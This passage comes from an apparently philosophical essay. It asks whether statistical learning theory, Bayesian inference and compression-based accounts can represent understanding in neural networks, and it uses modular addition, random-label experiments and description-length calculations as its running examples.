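Corfield and colleagues show that Popper's dimension can differ greatly from the VC dimension, though the two sound alike. For example, the theory that a straight line separates two groups of points has a Popper dimension of two, because three points in a row, labelled yes, no, yes, refute it. Its VC dimension is three, because a line can separate three points that are not in a row, however they are labelled. In spaces with more dimensions, the Popper dimension of the corresponding theory stays at two while the VC dimension rises. Popper also misapplied his definition. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses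 a dimension of five, but three observed positions in a straight line would refute it.

Corfield and colleagues also suggest, more charitably, that Popper was interested in a different activity. Suppose someone proposes that a flat surface separates men from women by height, weight and waist size. A Popperian who has measured one woman and one man would look for another woman whose measurements lie on the line through the first two, just beyond the man's. One such woman would refute the proposal. Vapnik's learner doesn't choose whom to measure, and works out how reliably the surface will classify the next person.

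Scientists and the public both need to know how far they can rely on a well-tested theory's predictions, such as the date of the next solar eclipse. Corfield and colleagues find nothing about this in Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. They suggest that statistical learning theory could fill the gap by describing how accurate a theory is likely to be. Popper might have accepted this, even though he rejected the idea that evidence makes a theory probably true.

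Aiming for accurate prediction can mean choosing a hypothesis known to be false. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson cite Vapnik's remark that even someone who knows the degree of the polynomial behind the data should often fit one of lower degree, because a small sample cannot determine all the coefficients. This does not rule out statistical learning theory as an account of understanding, because Freeborn allows an adequate model to idealize. But the learner chooses the lower degree because the sample is small, and could do so without tracking anything that an idealized model is supposed to track.

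### Networks that fit random labels

Large networks fall in the same category as lookup tables on these measures. A network with *P* parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most 2 to the power 32*P* different functions. With 7,661 training cases, the finite-class bound drops below 1 only if the network has 345 parameters or fewer, and even small transformers have many thousands.

For some time, it remained possible that gradient descent reaches only a small set of the functions a network can compute. If so, the classical explanation would still work.

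Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2017. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the experiment, Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard set of labelled images with random ones, so that there was no pattern to learn. Popular networks still reached almost zero training error, but they did badly on new images. With the original labels, the same networks had low error on both the training images and new ones.

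This result rules out a small reachable set, because if training could reach only a few functions, it would almost never find one that fitted random labels. Real labels may still lead training to a much narrower range of functions, but that does not help uniform convergence, because the class in the theorem has to include every function the learner might have returned. Zhang's team also switched off three techniques for limiting overfitting: altering the training images, penalizing large parameters and randomly disabling parts of the network during training. Performance on new images got slightly worse but remained very good.

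The experiment undermined the explanation that networks generalize because their capacity is low, but it did not refute any theorem. Uniform convergence gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution, and a learner without one may still do well on the distributions it encounters. The experiment also made the earlier distinction between rules and tables less clear. By the capacity measure, these networks could store arbitrary answers, and they did so when trained on random labels, yet they predicted new cases well when trained on real labels.

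### Noise and double descent

Benign interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly and still predicting new cases well. It causes a further problem for the theory when the data contain errors. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new cases, even the best possible function has a true risk of 10 percent. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, has a training error of zero, so the gap between its training error and its true risk is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it is trained on.

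Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on this gap are vacuous for such learners. This is slightly too strong, since a proof that the gap was at most 12 points would still be informative. But the classical guarantee was that the gap would shrink toward zero with more data, and for these learners it cannot. The argument also doesn't apply when the labels have no noise. In modular addition, every label is correct, so a learner can fit the training data perfectly and have no gap, and the only obstacle to a guarantee is the size of the class.

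Benign interpolation also conflicts with a standard textbook account. On that account, as a class becomes more flexible, the error on new cases first falls, because the class contains better functions, and then rises, because the learner starts fitting chance features of the sample. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that this U-shaped curve holds only up to the point where the class is just flexible enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They observed this "double descent" in neural networks, decision trees and methods that combine many predictors.

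Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that the second fall disappears for several of these methods if researchers measure flexibility differently, but their criticism did not cover deep networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that deep networks generalize better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain. They describe a shift in research from worst-case proofs toward accurate predictions of typical training, including how error falls as networks and datasets grow.

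Other researchers look for the explanation in the learner's preference among functions that fit the data equally well, which they often describe as a preference for simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the word "simple" explains much, and the dispute is over what could justify such a preference. These explanations matter for statistical learning theory because they shift the focus from the size of the function class to properties of the individual function that training returns.

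### One function in many classes

This move exposes a limit that would remain even if someone explained benign interpolation. Uniform convergence gives a guarantee for a class of functions, while people attribute understanding to one trained system. For addition modulo 113, the bound is 0.1 percent when the function is treated as a member of the class of 113 rules, and 7.9 when it is treated as a member of the class of all tables. The function is the same in both cases, and the bounds differ because of what else the learner might have returned.

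A small class need not contain anything that looks like a rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the same guarantees would apply to a low-capacity class made entirely of complicated functions. Suppose a learner must choose among 113 tables, one of them the correct addition table and the rest filled in at random. If it finds one that fits all its training pairs, it gets the same bound of 0.1 percent as the learner with the 113 rules, even though it answers every question by looking up a row. Someone had to include the correct table beforehand, just as someone had to include addition in the family of rules. The bound separates learners with few options from learners with many, which matches the difference between rules and stored answers in ordinary cases, but not in this one.

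A nearest-neighbour method keeps all its training cases and predicts that a new case will resemble the most similar stored ones. It stores more as the data grow, so it memorizes by the definition used here. Yet Harman and Kulkarni list certain nearest-neighbour methods among those whose error approaches the lowest possible as data accumulate. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, asks what a science would look like if it took this method as its final theory. It would have no laws or causal models, only a growing data bank that scientists would consult for every prediction.

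Strevens also doubts that low capacity matches what people value in a good explanation. Newton's theory of gravity covers a huge range of phenomena with a few laws, but it can also fit many observations that seem to conflict with it if astronomers can posit unseen bodies. They explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus this way and found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury and proposed a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist. Strevens suggests that the theory has this freedom partly because it applies to all matter, which also makes it unifying. He allows that a revised measure of capacity that counted unseen bodies as well as known ones might do better.

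Some newer bounds do apply to individual networks. They use a prior *P*(*h*), a set of weights on functions fixed before seeing the data. In the simplest version, ln(1/*P*(*h*)) replaces ln |*H*|, so functions with more weight get a better guarantee. Some of these bounds are informative for large networks that can be compressed. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, however, such bounds are tight only if the prior gives high weight to the functions that fit the data, which is an assumption about the problem. Because the prior assigns weights to functions, the completed addition table and the rule *a* + *b*, which compute the same function, get the same weight and the same bound.

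### Whether anything beyond reliability needs representing

In *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices* (2009), Paul Thagard objected that inductive inference aims at understanding as well as reliability. Harman and Kulkarni (2009) reply in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* that statistical learning theory can accommodate this aim. Someone who wants understanding can choose a class *H* of functions that would provide it, or can arrange the classes in structural risk minimization so that the learner prefers such functions.

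This is a reasonable way to build a learner, but it does not help the theory represent understanding. The person choosing the class must already know which functions would provide understanding, and the theorems apply equally well to the 113 tables. Harman and Kulkarni's vocabulary shows how little the theory distinguishes between these functions. They use "rule" for the function computed by any fixed network and for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a lookup table is a rule in the same sense.

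A more committed reliabilist could reject the demand altogether, because no mistake could ever reveal that the completed table lacks an understanding that the rule *a* + *b* has. In realistic cases, a learner that merely fits its data will eventually make errors that a better one avoids. If so, testing on more cases, and more varied ones, would reveal any difference that matters, and any remaining difference would only be in how people prefer to describe machines.

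Harman and Kulkarni do not go this far. They say that statistical learning theory is only part of an account of inductive reasoning, and that they concentrated on it because it allows proofs. The stronger position is still worth taking seriously because it explains why engineers can often ignore the question of understanding. Its explanation is that there is no further difference to represent. Anyone who accepts this concedes that the theory does not represent one. The position also needs a way to choose the more varied cases, since true risk is defined for a single distribution.

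The position is least convincing for learners that predict equally well but differ in how much they can derive, as Newton and Gauss do on planetary orbits. A reliabilist must either deny that Gauss understood more about gravity or point to a difference in other predictions, such as the one about four-dimensional space, a case that no sample of actual orbits includes.

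## The Bayesian view: probability spread over hypotheses

Gauss's field and Newton's law fit planetary orbits equally well, so error rates on those orbits cannot be used to rank the field above the law. Bayesian probability could still rank them, because it assigns probabilities to hypotheses as well as to observations, and two hypotheses that fit the same data can have different probabilities.

### Weighing a rule against a table

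Thomas Bayes worked out how to infer the probability of a cause from its observed effects, in a paper that his friend Richard Price published in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace found the result independently. As Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, he turned it into a general method of scientific inference and applied it to astronomy, population figures and the reliability of witnesses. In modern notation, for a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

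*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E*).

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. *P*(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence in advance. The result, *P*(*H* | *E*), is the posterior. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises its probability. When there are two rival hypotheses, *P*(*E*) cancels out:

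posterior odds = prior odds × *P*(*E* | *H*₁) / *P*(*E* | *H*₂).

The last ratio is called the Bayes factor. Suppose one hypothesis gives a coin a 90 percent chance of heads and another gives it 40 percent. Two heads in a row have probability 0.81 under the first and 0.16 under the second, so the Bayes factor is about 5. People who start with different odds on the two hypotheses all multiply those odds by about 5. Sprenger (2019) explains in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* that Bayesians rely on this agreement to defend their method against the charge of arbitrariness. Unless the priors are extreme, enough good evidence will bring people's beliefs close together.

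Many hypotheses leave something open, as the family of rules *a* + *b* + *k* leaves open which of 113 values *k* has. The probability such a family gives to the data, called the marginal likelihood, is the average over its members, weighted by their priors. If we compared only best fits, the rules and the lookup tables would tie, because some table also matches addition perfectly. The tables have a lower marginal likelihood because nearly all of them get the data wrong.

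Suppose a learner sees *n* different pairs with their correct answers. On the rule family, the first answer has probability 1/113, because *k* could be anything. That answer settles *k*, and every later answer has probability 1, so the marginal likelihood is 1/113 for any *n*. If the table entries are independent and evenly weighted guesses, every answer has probability 1/113, and the marginal likelihood is 1/113ⁿ. Therefore

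Bayes factor for the rules = (1/113) / (1/113ⁿ) = 113ⁿ⁻¹.

The first pair is no evidence either way, and each later pair multiplies the odds in favor of the rule family by 113. If the rule family starts out a million times less likely than the tables, its odds are 1 to 78 after three pairs, 1.4 to 1 after four, and 163 to 1 after five. The tables spread their probability over every possible set of answers, so they assigned very little to the one that came up. This lowers their odds without a separate penalty for flexibility.

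The result also holds if the data contain some mistakes. Suppose the rule family gives each answer a 1 percent chance of being wrong, with errors spread evenly over the other 112 numbers. Once *k* is clear, a correct answer multiplies the odds for the rules by about 112, and a wrong one divides them by about 99. One wrong answer therefore cancels roughly one correct answer, and a thousand examples with ten wrong answers would still favour the rules overwhelmingly.

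Marginal likelihood is higher for a family that concentrates its predictions on the observed data, whether or not the family contains anything like a rule. After a few pairs, the previous section's family of 113 tables, one correct and the rest random, has practically the same marginal likelihood as the family of 113 rules. The Bayesian view provides an argument against the family of tables that uniform convergence does not. Hardly any selection of 113 tables includes the addition table, so nobody without advance knowledge of the answers should give this particular selection more than a minute prior probability.

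The completed table and the rule *a* + *b* compute the same function, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 however many input-output pairs the learner sees. Someone can assign different probabilities to "this network looks up a row" and "this network computes a sum", but only another kind of evidence, such as the network's activations, could change the odds between them.

### Networks as priors over functions

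The same formalism applies to networks if the prior is *P*(*f*), the chance that random parameters compute *f*. Mingard and colleagues measured this prior for functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-digit binary strings. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random parameters 100 million times and recorded which functions came up. They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a single string and calculating how far a standard compression method could shorten it.

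Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity *K*:

*P*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants. A bias of this kind has to be very strong to have any effect, because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. If *P*(*f*) falls as 2^(−*K*), a function that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely, but there are also about a thousand times as many functions of that complexity. The two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. With a much weaker bias, the complex functions would win by sheer number.

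Earlier research had found this bias in the prior but could not show that it was why networks generalize, because nobody could change the bias much while leaving the rest of the network alone. Mingard and colleagues found a way to do so in a ten-layer network with an S-shaped nonlinear function, where drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution weakens the bias. They trained a narrow-start and a wide-start version to zero training error on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts each, and tested them on the other 64. The wide-start version made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, but both versions did badly when it was very complex.

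Even in the wide-start network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions grew with complexity by more than this preference could offset, and training did not make up the difference. The experiment is good evidence that the bias causes generalization on simple targets, at least in networks this small. It also shows that the bias alone does not explain generalization, because the targets must be simple too. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner does better than any other. Whether we have reason to expect simple targets is a separate question.

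The marginal likelihood of a network has a concrete meaning here. It is the chance that a network with random parameters already fits the whole training set *S*, and Mingard and colleagues connect it to the expected error *ε* on new cases through an approximate bound for *m* training cases:

*P*(*S*) ≲ e^(−*mε*), so that *ε* ≲ ln(1/*P*(*S*)) / *m*.

In the arithmetic example with 7,661 training pairs, *P*(*S*) is 1/113 for the rule family, which gives an error of at most about 0.06 percent. For the tables, the bound is 4.7, which is again uninformative. These results are close to those from the finite-class bound in the previous section, but the bound now depends on the probability that the learner's prior gives to the data, and no longer directly on the number of functions the learner could return.

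Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses this change to argue that benign interpolation never required a new theory. He contrasts restrictions, which rule functions out, with what he calls soft inductive biases, which make some functions less preferred but leave them available. His simplest example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. It fits data from a simple curve with its low-order terms, but can still fit pure noise perfectly by using the high-order ones. In another experiment, on three problems with varying amounts of data, a penalized polynomial of order 15 always did as well as or better than unpenalized polynomials of order 2 and order 15.

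In 2020, Wilson and Pavel Izmailov reproduced the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses a probability distribution over functions. It fitted a set of labelled images perfectly even after they altered some of the labels, and its performance on new images declined gradually as they altered more. The marginal likelihood also fell as they altered more labels, both for the Gaussian process and for a deep network. Measures of capacity such as the VC dimension cannot reflect this difference. Wilson also cites a guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 percent of new images from a standard set with ten categories, where guessing would misclassify 90 percent.

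A well-known textbook teaches that the marginal likelihood favours polynomials of intermediate order. Wilson considers this an artefact of a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. He notes that if the prior makes high-order coefficients likely to be smaller, the marginal likelihood can favour polynomials of arbitrarily high order. The marginal likelihood therefore evaluates a family together with a prior, and changing the prior can change which family it favours.

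### Explanatory values from Bayes' rule

Philosophers and psychologists have found that people judge explanations by several standards, including accuracy, simplicity and how well an explanation connects different facts. A posterior probability is a single number, which seems to leave no place for this variety. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that the standards correspond to different parts of the Bayesian calculation. They take the logarithm of Bayes' theorem, which turns multiplication into addition. For an explanation *H* and facts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

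Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *H*) + log [*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *H*) / Π *P*(*x*ᵢ | *H*)] + log *P*(*H*).

The first term, called descriptiveness, measures how well the explanation predicts each fact taken alone. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated. The third is the prior, which includes simplicity and background knowledge.

In the arithmetic example, the rule family with unknown *k* and the independent table differ only in co-explanation. Both give each answer, taken alone, a probability of 1/113, so they are equally descriptive. The table has no co-explanation because its entries are independent of each other. The rule family's co-explanation is (*n* − 1) log 113, which equals the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so its entire advantage comes from making each answer informative about the others.

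But once *k* is known, the same measure oddly gives the rule *a* + *b* perfect descriptiveness and zero co-explanation, since the rule by itself predicts every answer with certainty. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept this result because facts can't help predict one another when an explanation already makes each of them certain. They also note that the division between descriptiveness and co-explanation depends on which variables people use. If doctors recorded temperature minus blood oxygen instead of temperature, some of a diagnosis's co-explanation would become descriptiveness, although the total would stay the same. Whether such measures capture unification therefore remains open.

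The derivation is also less complete for simplicity than for the other values. Descriptiveness and co-explanation follow from the laws of probability once someone has stated the hypothesis. Simplicity enters through the prior, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo allow it to be any measure of how straightforward an explanation is, depending on context. Someone who values complicated explanations could put that preference into the prior and still obey Bayes' theorem.

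### Whether trained networks are Bayesian learners

The Bayesian view doesn't require networks to carry out Bayesian calculations. Gradient descent never calculates a posterior, but it could still find each function about as often as sampling from the posterior would. Researchers can test this by comparing two procedures. In one, they draw random parameters and keep only the draws that fit the training data, which amounts to sampling from the posterior. In the other, they train many networks from random starts and count how often they get each function.

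Mingard and colleagues report that the two procedures approximately agree across many datasets and network designs, and also on the strings of seven digits. They also made a prediction without sampling the posterior directly. A function with error rate *ε* gets *m* random training cases right with probability (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, so they estimated this likelihood for each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior. This prediction matched the main trends in what trained networks learned, for both the narrow-start and wide-start versions. Wilson cites a related 2022 finding by Chiang and colleagues that drawing parameters at random until some fitted the data could generalize about as well as ordinary training.

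In theory, the match is exact for Langevin training, in which each step of gradient descent includes a suitable amount of random noise. The parameters eventually settle into a stable distribution, which is the Bayesian posterior. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, use this result to study networks without specifying the details of training. They point out that it leaves out anything that depends on the path training takes, such as the order of the training examples. Timing can matter a great deal, because some networks trained on modular addition fit all their training pairs long before they begin to answer new pairs correctly, a pattern called grokking. Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when training error first reached zero, which would be too early for such a network to have found the rule.

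The Bayesian mathematics is also simplest in a case that has little bearing on understanding. When a network's layers are very wide compared with the number of training examples, its posterior is that of a Gaussian process, and physicists can calculate its predictions exactly. But as Helias and colleagues explain, the internal representations in this case do not depend on what the network is learning to predict. A network trained to detect cats and one trained to detect indoor scenes would arrange the same photographs in the same way. To describe how training shapes representations, theorists have to let the number of examples grow along with the width, and they are still working out how to do this.

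Even an exact match would describe many training runs, not the beliefs of any one network. If the posterior odds for the rule are 163 to 1, sampling from the posterior returns the rule in about 163 runs out of 164 and a table in the other. The odds are the same for all 164 networks, including the one that has only stored its examples.

A single trained network might still behave like a Bayesian reasoner while it is in use. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt without any change to their parameters. Some researchers have proposed that this ability, called in-context learning, is a form of Bayesian updating. One test uses data whose order does not matter, such as coin tosses. A Bayesian's predictions must then satisfy the martingale property, which means that the current prediction equals the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by how likely the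 Bayesian thinks each is.

Laplace's rule of succession illustrates that a Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of its possible updated values, weighted by the probability of each outcome. After two heads in three tosses, the rule gives a probability of 3/5 for heads on the next toss. Another head would raise this to 4/6 and a tail would lower it to 3/6, so the weighted average is (3/5 × 4/6) + (2/5 × 3/6) = 3/5. A learner that instead moved to 0.8 after a head and 0.5 after a tail would have an average of 0.68, so it could expect before the toss to become more confident of heads.

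Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested language models for this property in 2024, found violations, and concluded that in-context learning in those models was not Bayesian. The models are now several generations old, so the finding may not hold for current ones. It is also evidence only against exact Bayesian updating, since a learner can fail the test slightly and still approximate Bayesian updating well enough for many purposes.

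Le Mouël and colleagues object to the whole comparison. They describe probability as a form of reasoning in which people state propositions and revise their confidence in them, and argue that deep learning bypasses this by fitting geometric surfaces between known points without representing uncertainty or using explicit logical structures. They are right that gradient descent does not revise a list of hypotheses. This refutes the idea that a network reasons as a Bayesian scientist does, but it does not affect the sampling results, which concern only how often training produces each function. It also does not show that networks lack understanding in Freeborn's sense, which does not require a system to state hypotheses or represent its own uncertainty.

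Freeborn discusses one kind of agent that would be Bayesian internally. According to Karl Friston's free energy principle, a living or artificial system maintains its order partly by using a generative model, a model of how hidden causes in the world produce what it senses. Its internal states encode approximate posterior beliefs about those causes, and it updates these beliefs and acts to make its sensations less surprising. Freeborn thinks such an agent would naturally count as having structural understanding, though not automatically reductive understanding. The boundary of sensors and actions that connects the agent to the world would play much the same role as his bridge principles.

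The structure of the generative model deserves the credit in this case, because flawless updating is not enough. An ideal Bayesian who believes that the entries of the addition table are independent will process all 7,661 training pairs without error and still assign a probability of 1/113 to every possible answer for a new pair.

### Probable claims and good accounts

Bayesian probability can rank Newton and Gauss after all, but in the wrong order for an account of understanding. Gauss's field implies that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A hypothesis cannot be more probable than something it implies, so the inverse-square law alone is at least as probable as Gauss's explanation of it. The most probable claims are often the least useful. For example, someone who believes only that every answer in the arithmetic task lies between 0 and 112 is certain to be right but understands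 nothing about addition.

Dellsén, in *Rational Understanding*, develops this problem with an imagined historian's book about European emigration to North America. Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99 percent probable. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. Dellsén argues that understanding a subject involves combining what one accepts about it, so if the historian may rely on each claim to understand the emigration, the historian may also rely on all of them together. The complete account can therefore be acceptable even though it almost certainly contains a false claim.

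High probability is not enough to make a claim acceptable either. The claim "this book contains at least one error" is about 99.996 percent probable, but anyone who accepted it along with everything in the book would contradict themselves. The lottery paradox has the same logic, since each ticket will very probably lose but one is certain to win.

One could respond by keeping a probability threshold and denying that claims acceptable separately are always acceptable together, but Dellsén argues that this would divide understanding arbitrarily. The historian could rely on harsh conditions in northern Europe, or on harsh conditions in southern Europe, but not on both at once, although only the two together explain why Europeans in general left. He adds that physicists use string theory to understand nature even if the evidence gives them little reason to think it true. That example is weaker,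 because a sceptic could say that physicists understand the theory but not yet nature.

Dellsén still uses probability, but he proposes using it to compare complete accounts of a subject. A complete account answers every question whose correct answer would add to understanding of the subject. Under his proposal, we may rely on a claim if the most probable complete account that includes it is more probable, by some chosen factor *r*, than the most probable complete account that denies it.

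A shorter book might make 100 independent claims, each 99 percent probable, that together settle all the relevant questions. The account on which every claim is true has a probability of about 37 percent. The most probable account on which any claim is false is 99 times less probable. If *r* is below 99, every claim in the book is acceptable, and so is their conjunction. The claim that the book contains an error is 63 percent probable but not acceptable, because its probability is spread over a huge number of separate accounts. Dellsén proves that claims that pass his test are always consistent with one another and that their conjunction also passes.

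The proposal also gives the right results for the arithmetic learners. After seeing the training pairs, a learner with the rule family has one complete account left and may rely on all its answers. A learner with independent entries still has 113 to the power 5,108 equally probable accounts, so it may not rely on any answer to a new pair.

The difficulty is that the ranking depends on which questions are on the list. Suppose one account has probability 0.6 but leaves open a question with ten equally likely answers, while its rival has probability 0.4 and answers that question. If the question is on the list, the first account must be completed with one of the ten answers, which lowers its probability to 0.06, and the rival ranks higher. If the question is off the list, the first account ranks higher. Dellsén includes a question if a correct answer to it would provide some understanding, and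 he leaves open whether the list should cover all possible questions or only those people are interested in. Someone must therefore already know what contributes to understanding before probability can be used to rank the accounts.

### The probability of a false model

Another problem is that scientific models are often deliberately inaccurate, like the equation that treats radioactive decay as smooth. If *P*(*H*) is the degree of belief that *H* is true, an idealized model should have a probability of zero, which Bayes' theorem can never raise. Yet scientists routinely compare idealized models by their posterior probabilities. Adding the hypothesis "none of these models is true" does not help, because it would take all the probability and leave every model at zero.

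Sprenger replies that these probabilities are degrees of belief under a supposition, not beliefs about what is actually true. When people agree that two sixes in two rolls of a fair die have probability 1/36, they suppose that the die is fair and work out what would follow, whether or not any perfectly fair die exists. Sprenger extends this idea to priors and posteriors, which he takes to be relative to an overarching model *M*. *P*_*M*(*H*) is the degree of belief that someone would have in *H* if they supposed that one of the hypotheses in *M* described the target correctly. Olav Vassend instead reads the probability of *H* as the degree of belief that *H* is closest to the truth among the available false hypotheses. Sprenger considers this reading compatible with his own.

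Dellsén avoids the problem by arguing that a scientist who uses a frictionless plane accepts only that friction is too small to matter for the purpose at hand, which may well be true and highly probable. But "the orbit is close enough to an ellipse" does not give each observation a definite probability, unlike an exact ellipse combined with a known measurement error. Bayesians would have to specify in much more detail what "close enough" means before they could calculate a Bayes factor, so Sprenger's solution is easier to use in practice.

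Sprenger's solution also fits Freeborn's view that an adequate model may idealize, but it requires the Bayesian to judge adequacy outside the calculation. Sprenger compares the Bayesian to an engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball without air resistance and must then judge from experience how far to trust the result. *P*_*M*(*H*) ranks the hypotheses in *M* against each other and does not measure how well any of them tracks the target. A Bayesian can compare *M* with other models in a larger collection, but must then judge whether that collection is adequate. Suppose the true operation is multiplication modulo 113 and *M* contains only the addition rules and the independent tables. The second or third pair will usually eliminate every addition rule, leaving the learner certain, relative to *M*, that the answers follow no pattern.

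## The compression view: understanding as a shorter description

On the compression view, data contain a pattern when a description shorter than the data can reproduce them, and a learner understands a domain to the extent that it has found such a description and can use it. For example, a few lines of code can reproduce all 7,661 training answers for multiplication modulo 113, so those answers follow a pattern even if nobody has listed multiplication as a hypothesis.

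Freeborn takes his notion of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991). A pattern is real if a finite set of instructions describes the data more briefly than a full list would and predicts existing or future data with reliability well above chance. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, uses a similar idea to define understanding. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more of the relevant information about it from a shorter accurate description.

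Wilkenfeld illustrates this with a fellow graduate student who memorized a whole proof in logic so he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the structure of the proof and the rules of the system, and works out the rest. The logician needs both a short description and a process for reconstructing the proof from it, and this process serves much the same purpose as Freeborn's derivation condition.

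The definition is comparative, so it doesn't exclude people who know very little. If Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows only that a meeting ran long, she still has some understanding of why he is late. His spouse understands it better, because she has sat through such meetings and can work out much more from the same fact.

### Code lengths and probabilities

The statistical version of this view is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen and later Peter Grünwald developed. For a hypothesis *H* and data *D*, it recommends the hypothesis with the smallest total

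*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to state whatever it leaves open about the data. The hypothesis compresses the data only if this total is smaller than the number of bits in a plain list. Grünwald, whom Wilkenfeld quotes, equates learning with finding regularity, so that people have learned more about their data the more they can compress them.

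Code lengths correspond to probabilities. Suppose someone sends messages as strings of 0s and 1s, and no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. Kraft's inequality then limits how many codewords can be short. The sum of 2^(−*ℓ*(*x*)) over all messages *x* is at most 1, where *ℓ*(*x*) is the length of the codeword for *x*. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that any such code therefore defines a set of probabilities that sum to at most 1, and that any probability distribution yields a code with lengths of about −log₂ *P*(*x*). For example, a message with probability 1/8 takes three bits.

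Applied to both parts of the formula, this gives

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) = −log₂ [*P*(*H*) × *P*(*D* | *H*)].

The expression in brackets is the numerator of Bayes' theorem, so the hypothesis with the shortest total description also has the highest posterior probability. The two views differ in how they interpret the numbers. A compressionist can assign a code length to an ellipse without believing that any planet moves on an exact ellipse, which avoids the Bayesian's difficulty with idealized models.

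### The training answers in bits

Each answer in the modular addition task is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. If the receiver already knows the input pairs, a list of all 7,661 training answers takes about 52,250 bits. For a lookup table that stores these answers, *L*(*D* | *H*) is zero but *L*(*H*) is about 52,250 bits, so the total is no shorter than the list.

For the rule *a* + *b* + *k*, the description consists of a short program and the value of *k*, which takes 6.82 bits. If the program takes 500 bits, the total is about 507, or 1 percent of the list. The list grows by 6.82 bits with every training pair while the rule's description stays the same length, so the rule's description is shorter from 75 pairs onward. This growth is the Bayes factor of 113 per pair expressed in bits, because log₂ 113 is 6.82. The program's length corresponds to the prior. Making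 a rule family a million times less likely than the tables at the start is equivalent to adding about 20 bits to its description.

The formula also works when the data contain mistakes. Suppose 77 of the 7,661 answers are wrong and the rule comes with an error rate of 1 percent. Each correct answer then takes 0.0145 bits and each wrong one about 13.5, or about 1,150 bits for all the answers. Adding the rule itself brings the total to about 1,650 bits, still far shorter than the list. A learner that stored every answer would use as many bits for each wrong answer as for each correct one.

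The compression view also rules out the family of 113 tables to which statistical learning theory gives the same guarantee as the 113 rules, because the correct table alone takes about 87,000 bits, more than the list of training answers.

### The shortest possible description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. The length of any particular program that does this is only an upper limit, because somebody might find a shorter one. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few short programs to describe the rest. A 507-bit description of 52,250 bits of data is therefore very unlikely to be luck.

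No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Gregory Chaitin also proved in 1974 that every formal system of proof has a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than *L*, although nearly all long strings do. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that *L* is often no more than a few thousand bits. Someone can prove that data have a short description by producing it, but cannot prove that a list of 52,250 bits has no description half as long. The compression view is therefore better at supporting a claim of understanding than at refuting one. If researchers fail to find a short description of a network, the network may have memorized its data, or they may have used a poor code.

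### Measuring a trained network

The crudest description of a network is a list of its parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, any network with more than about 1,630 parameters takes up more space than the training answers for modular addition, so almost no network would count as compressing them. Engineers can round the parameters of large language models to four bits or fewer with little loss of accuracy. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) object in *Requential Coding* that the length of such codes still grows with the number of parameters, however little the network has learned. A billion-parameter network trained on a handful of examples contains little information about them, but its code would take a billion bits even at one bit per parameter.

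A prequential code describes the training process instead. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training answers to a receiver who already has the questions. Both start with the same untrained network and training procedure.

1. The sender transmits a first batch of answers at full cost.
2. Both sides train their networks on that batch.
3. The sender encodes the next batch with the probabilities that the network now gives to the possible answers. An answer with probability *P* costs −log₂ *P* bits, so good predictions make the batch cheap.
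4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every answer.

By then the receiver also has an exact copy of the trained network, although the sender never transmitted its parameters. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used this method in 2018 and argued that the whole message must contain a description of the network. But every bit in the message encodes an answer, so it was unclear how many bits described the network.

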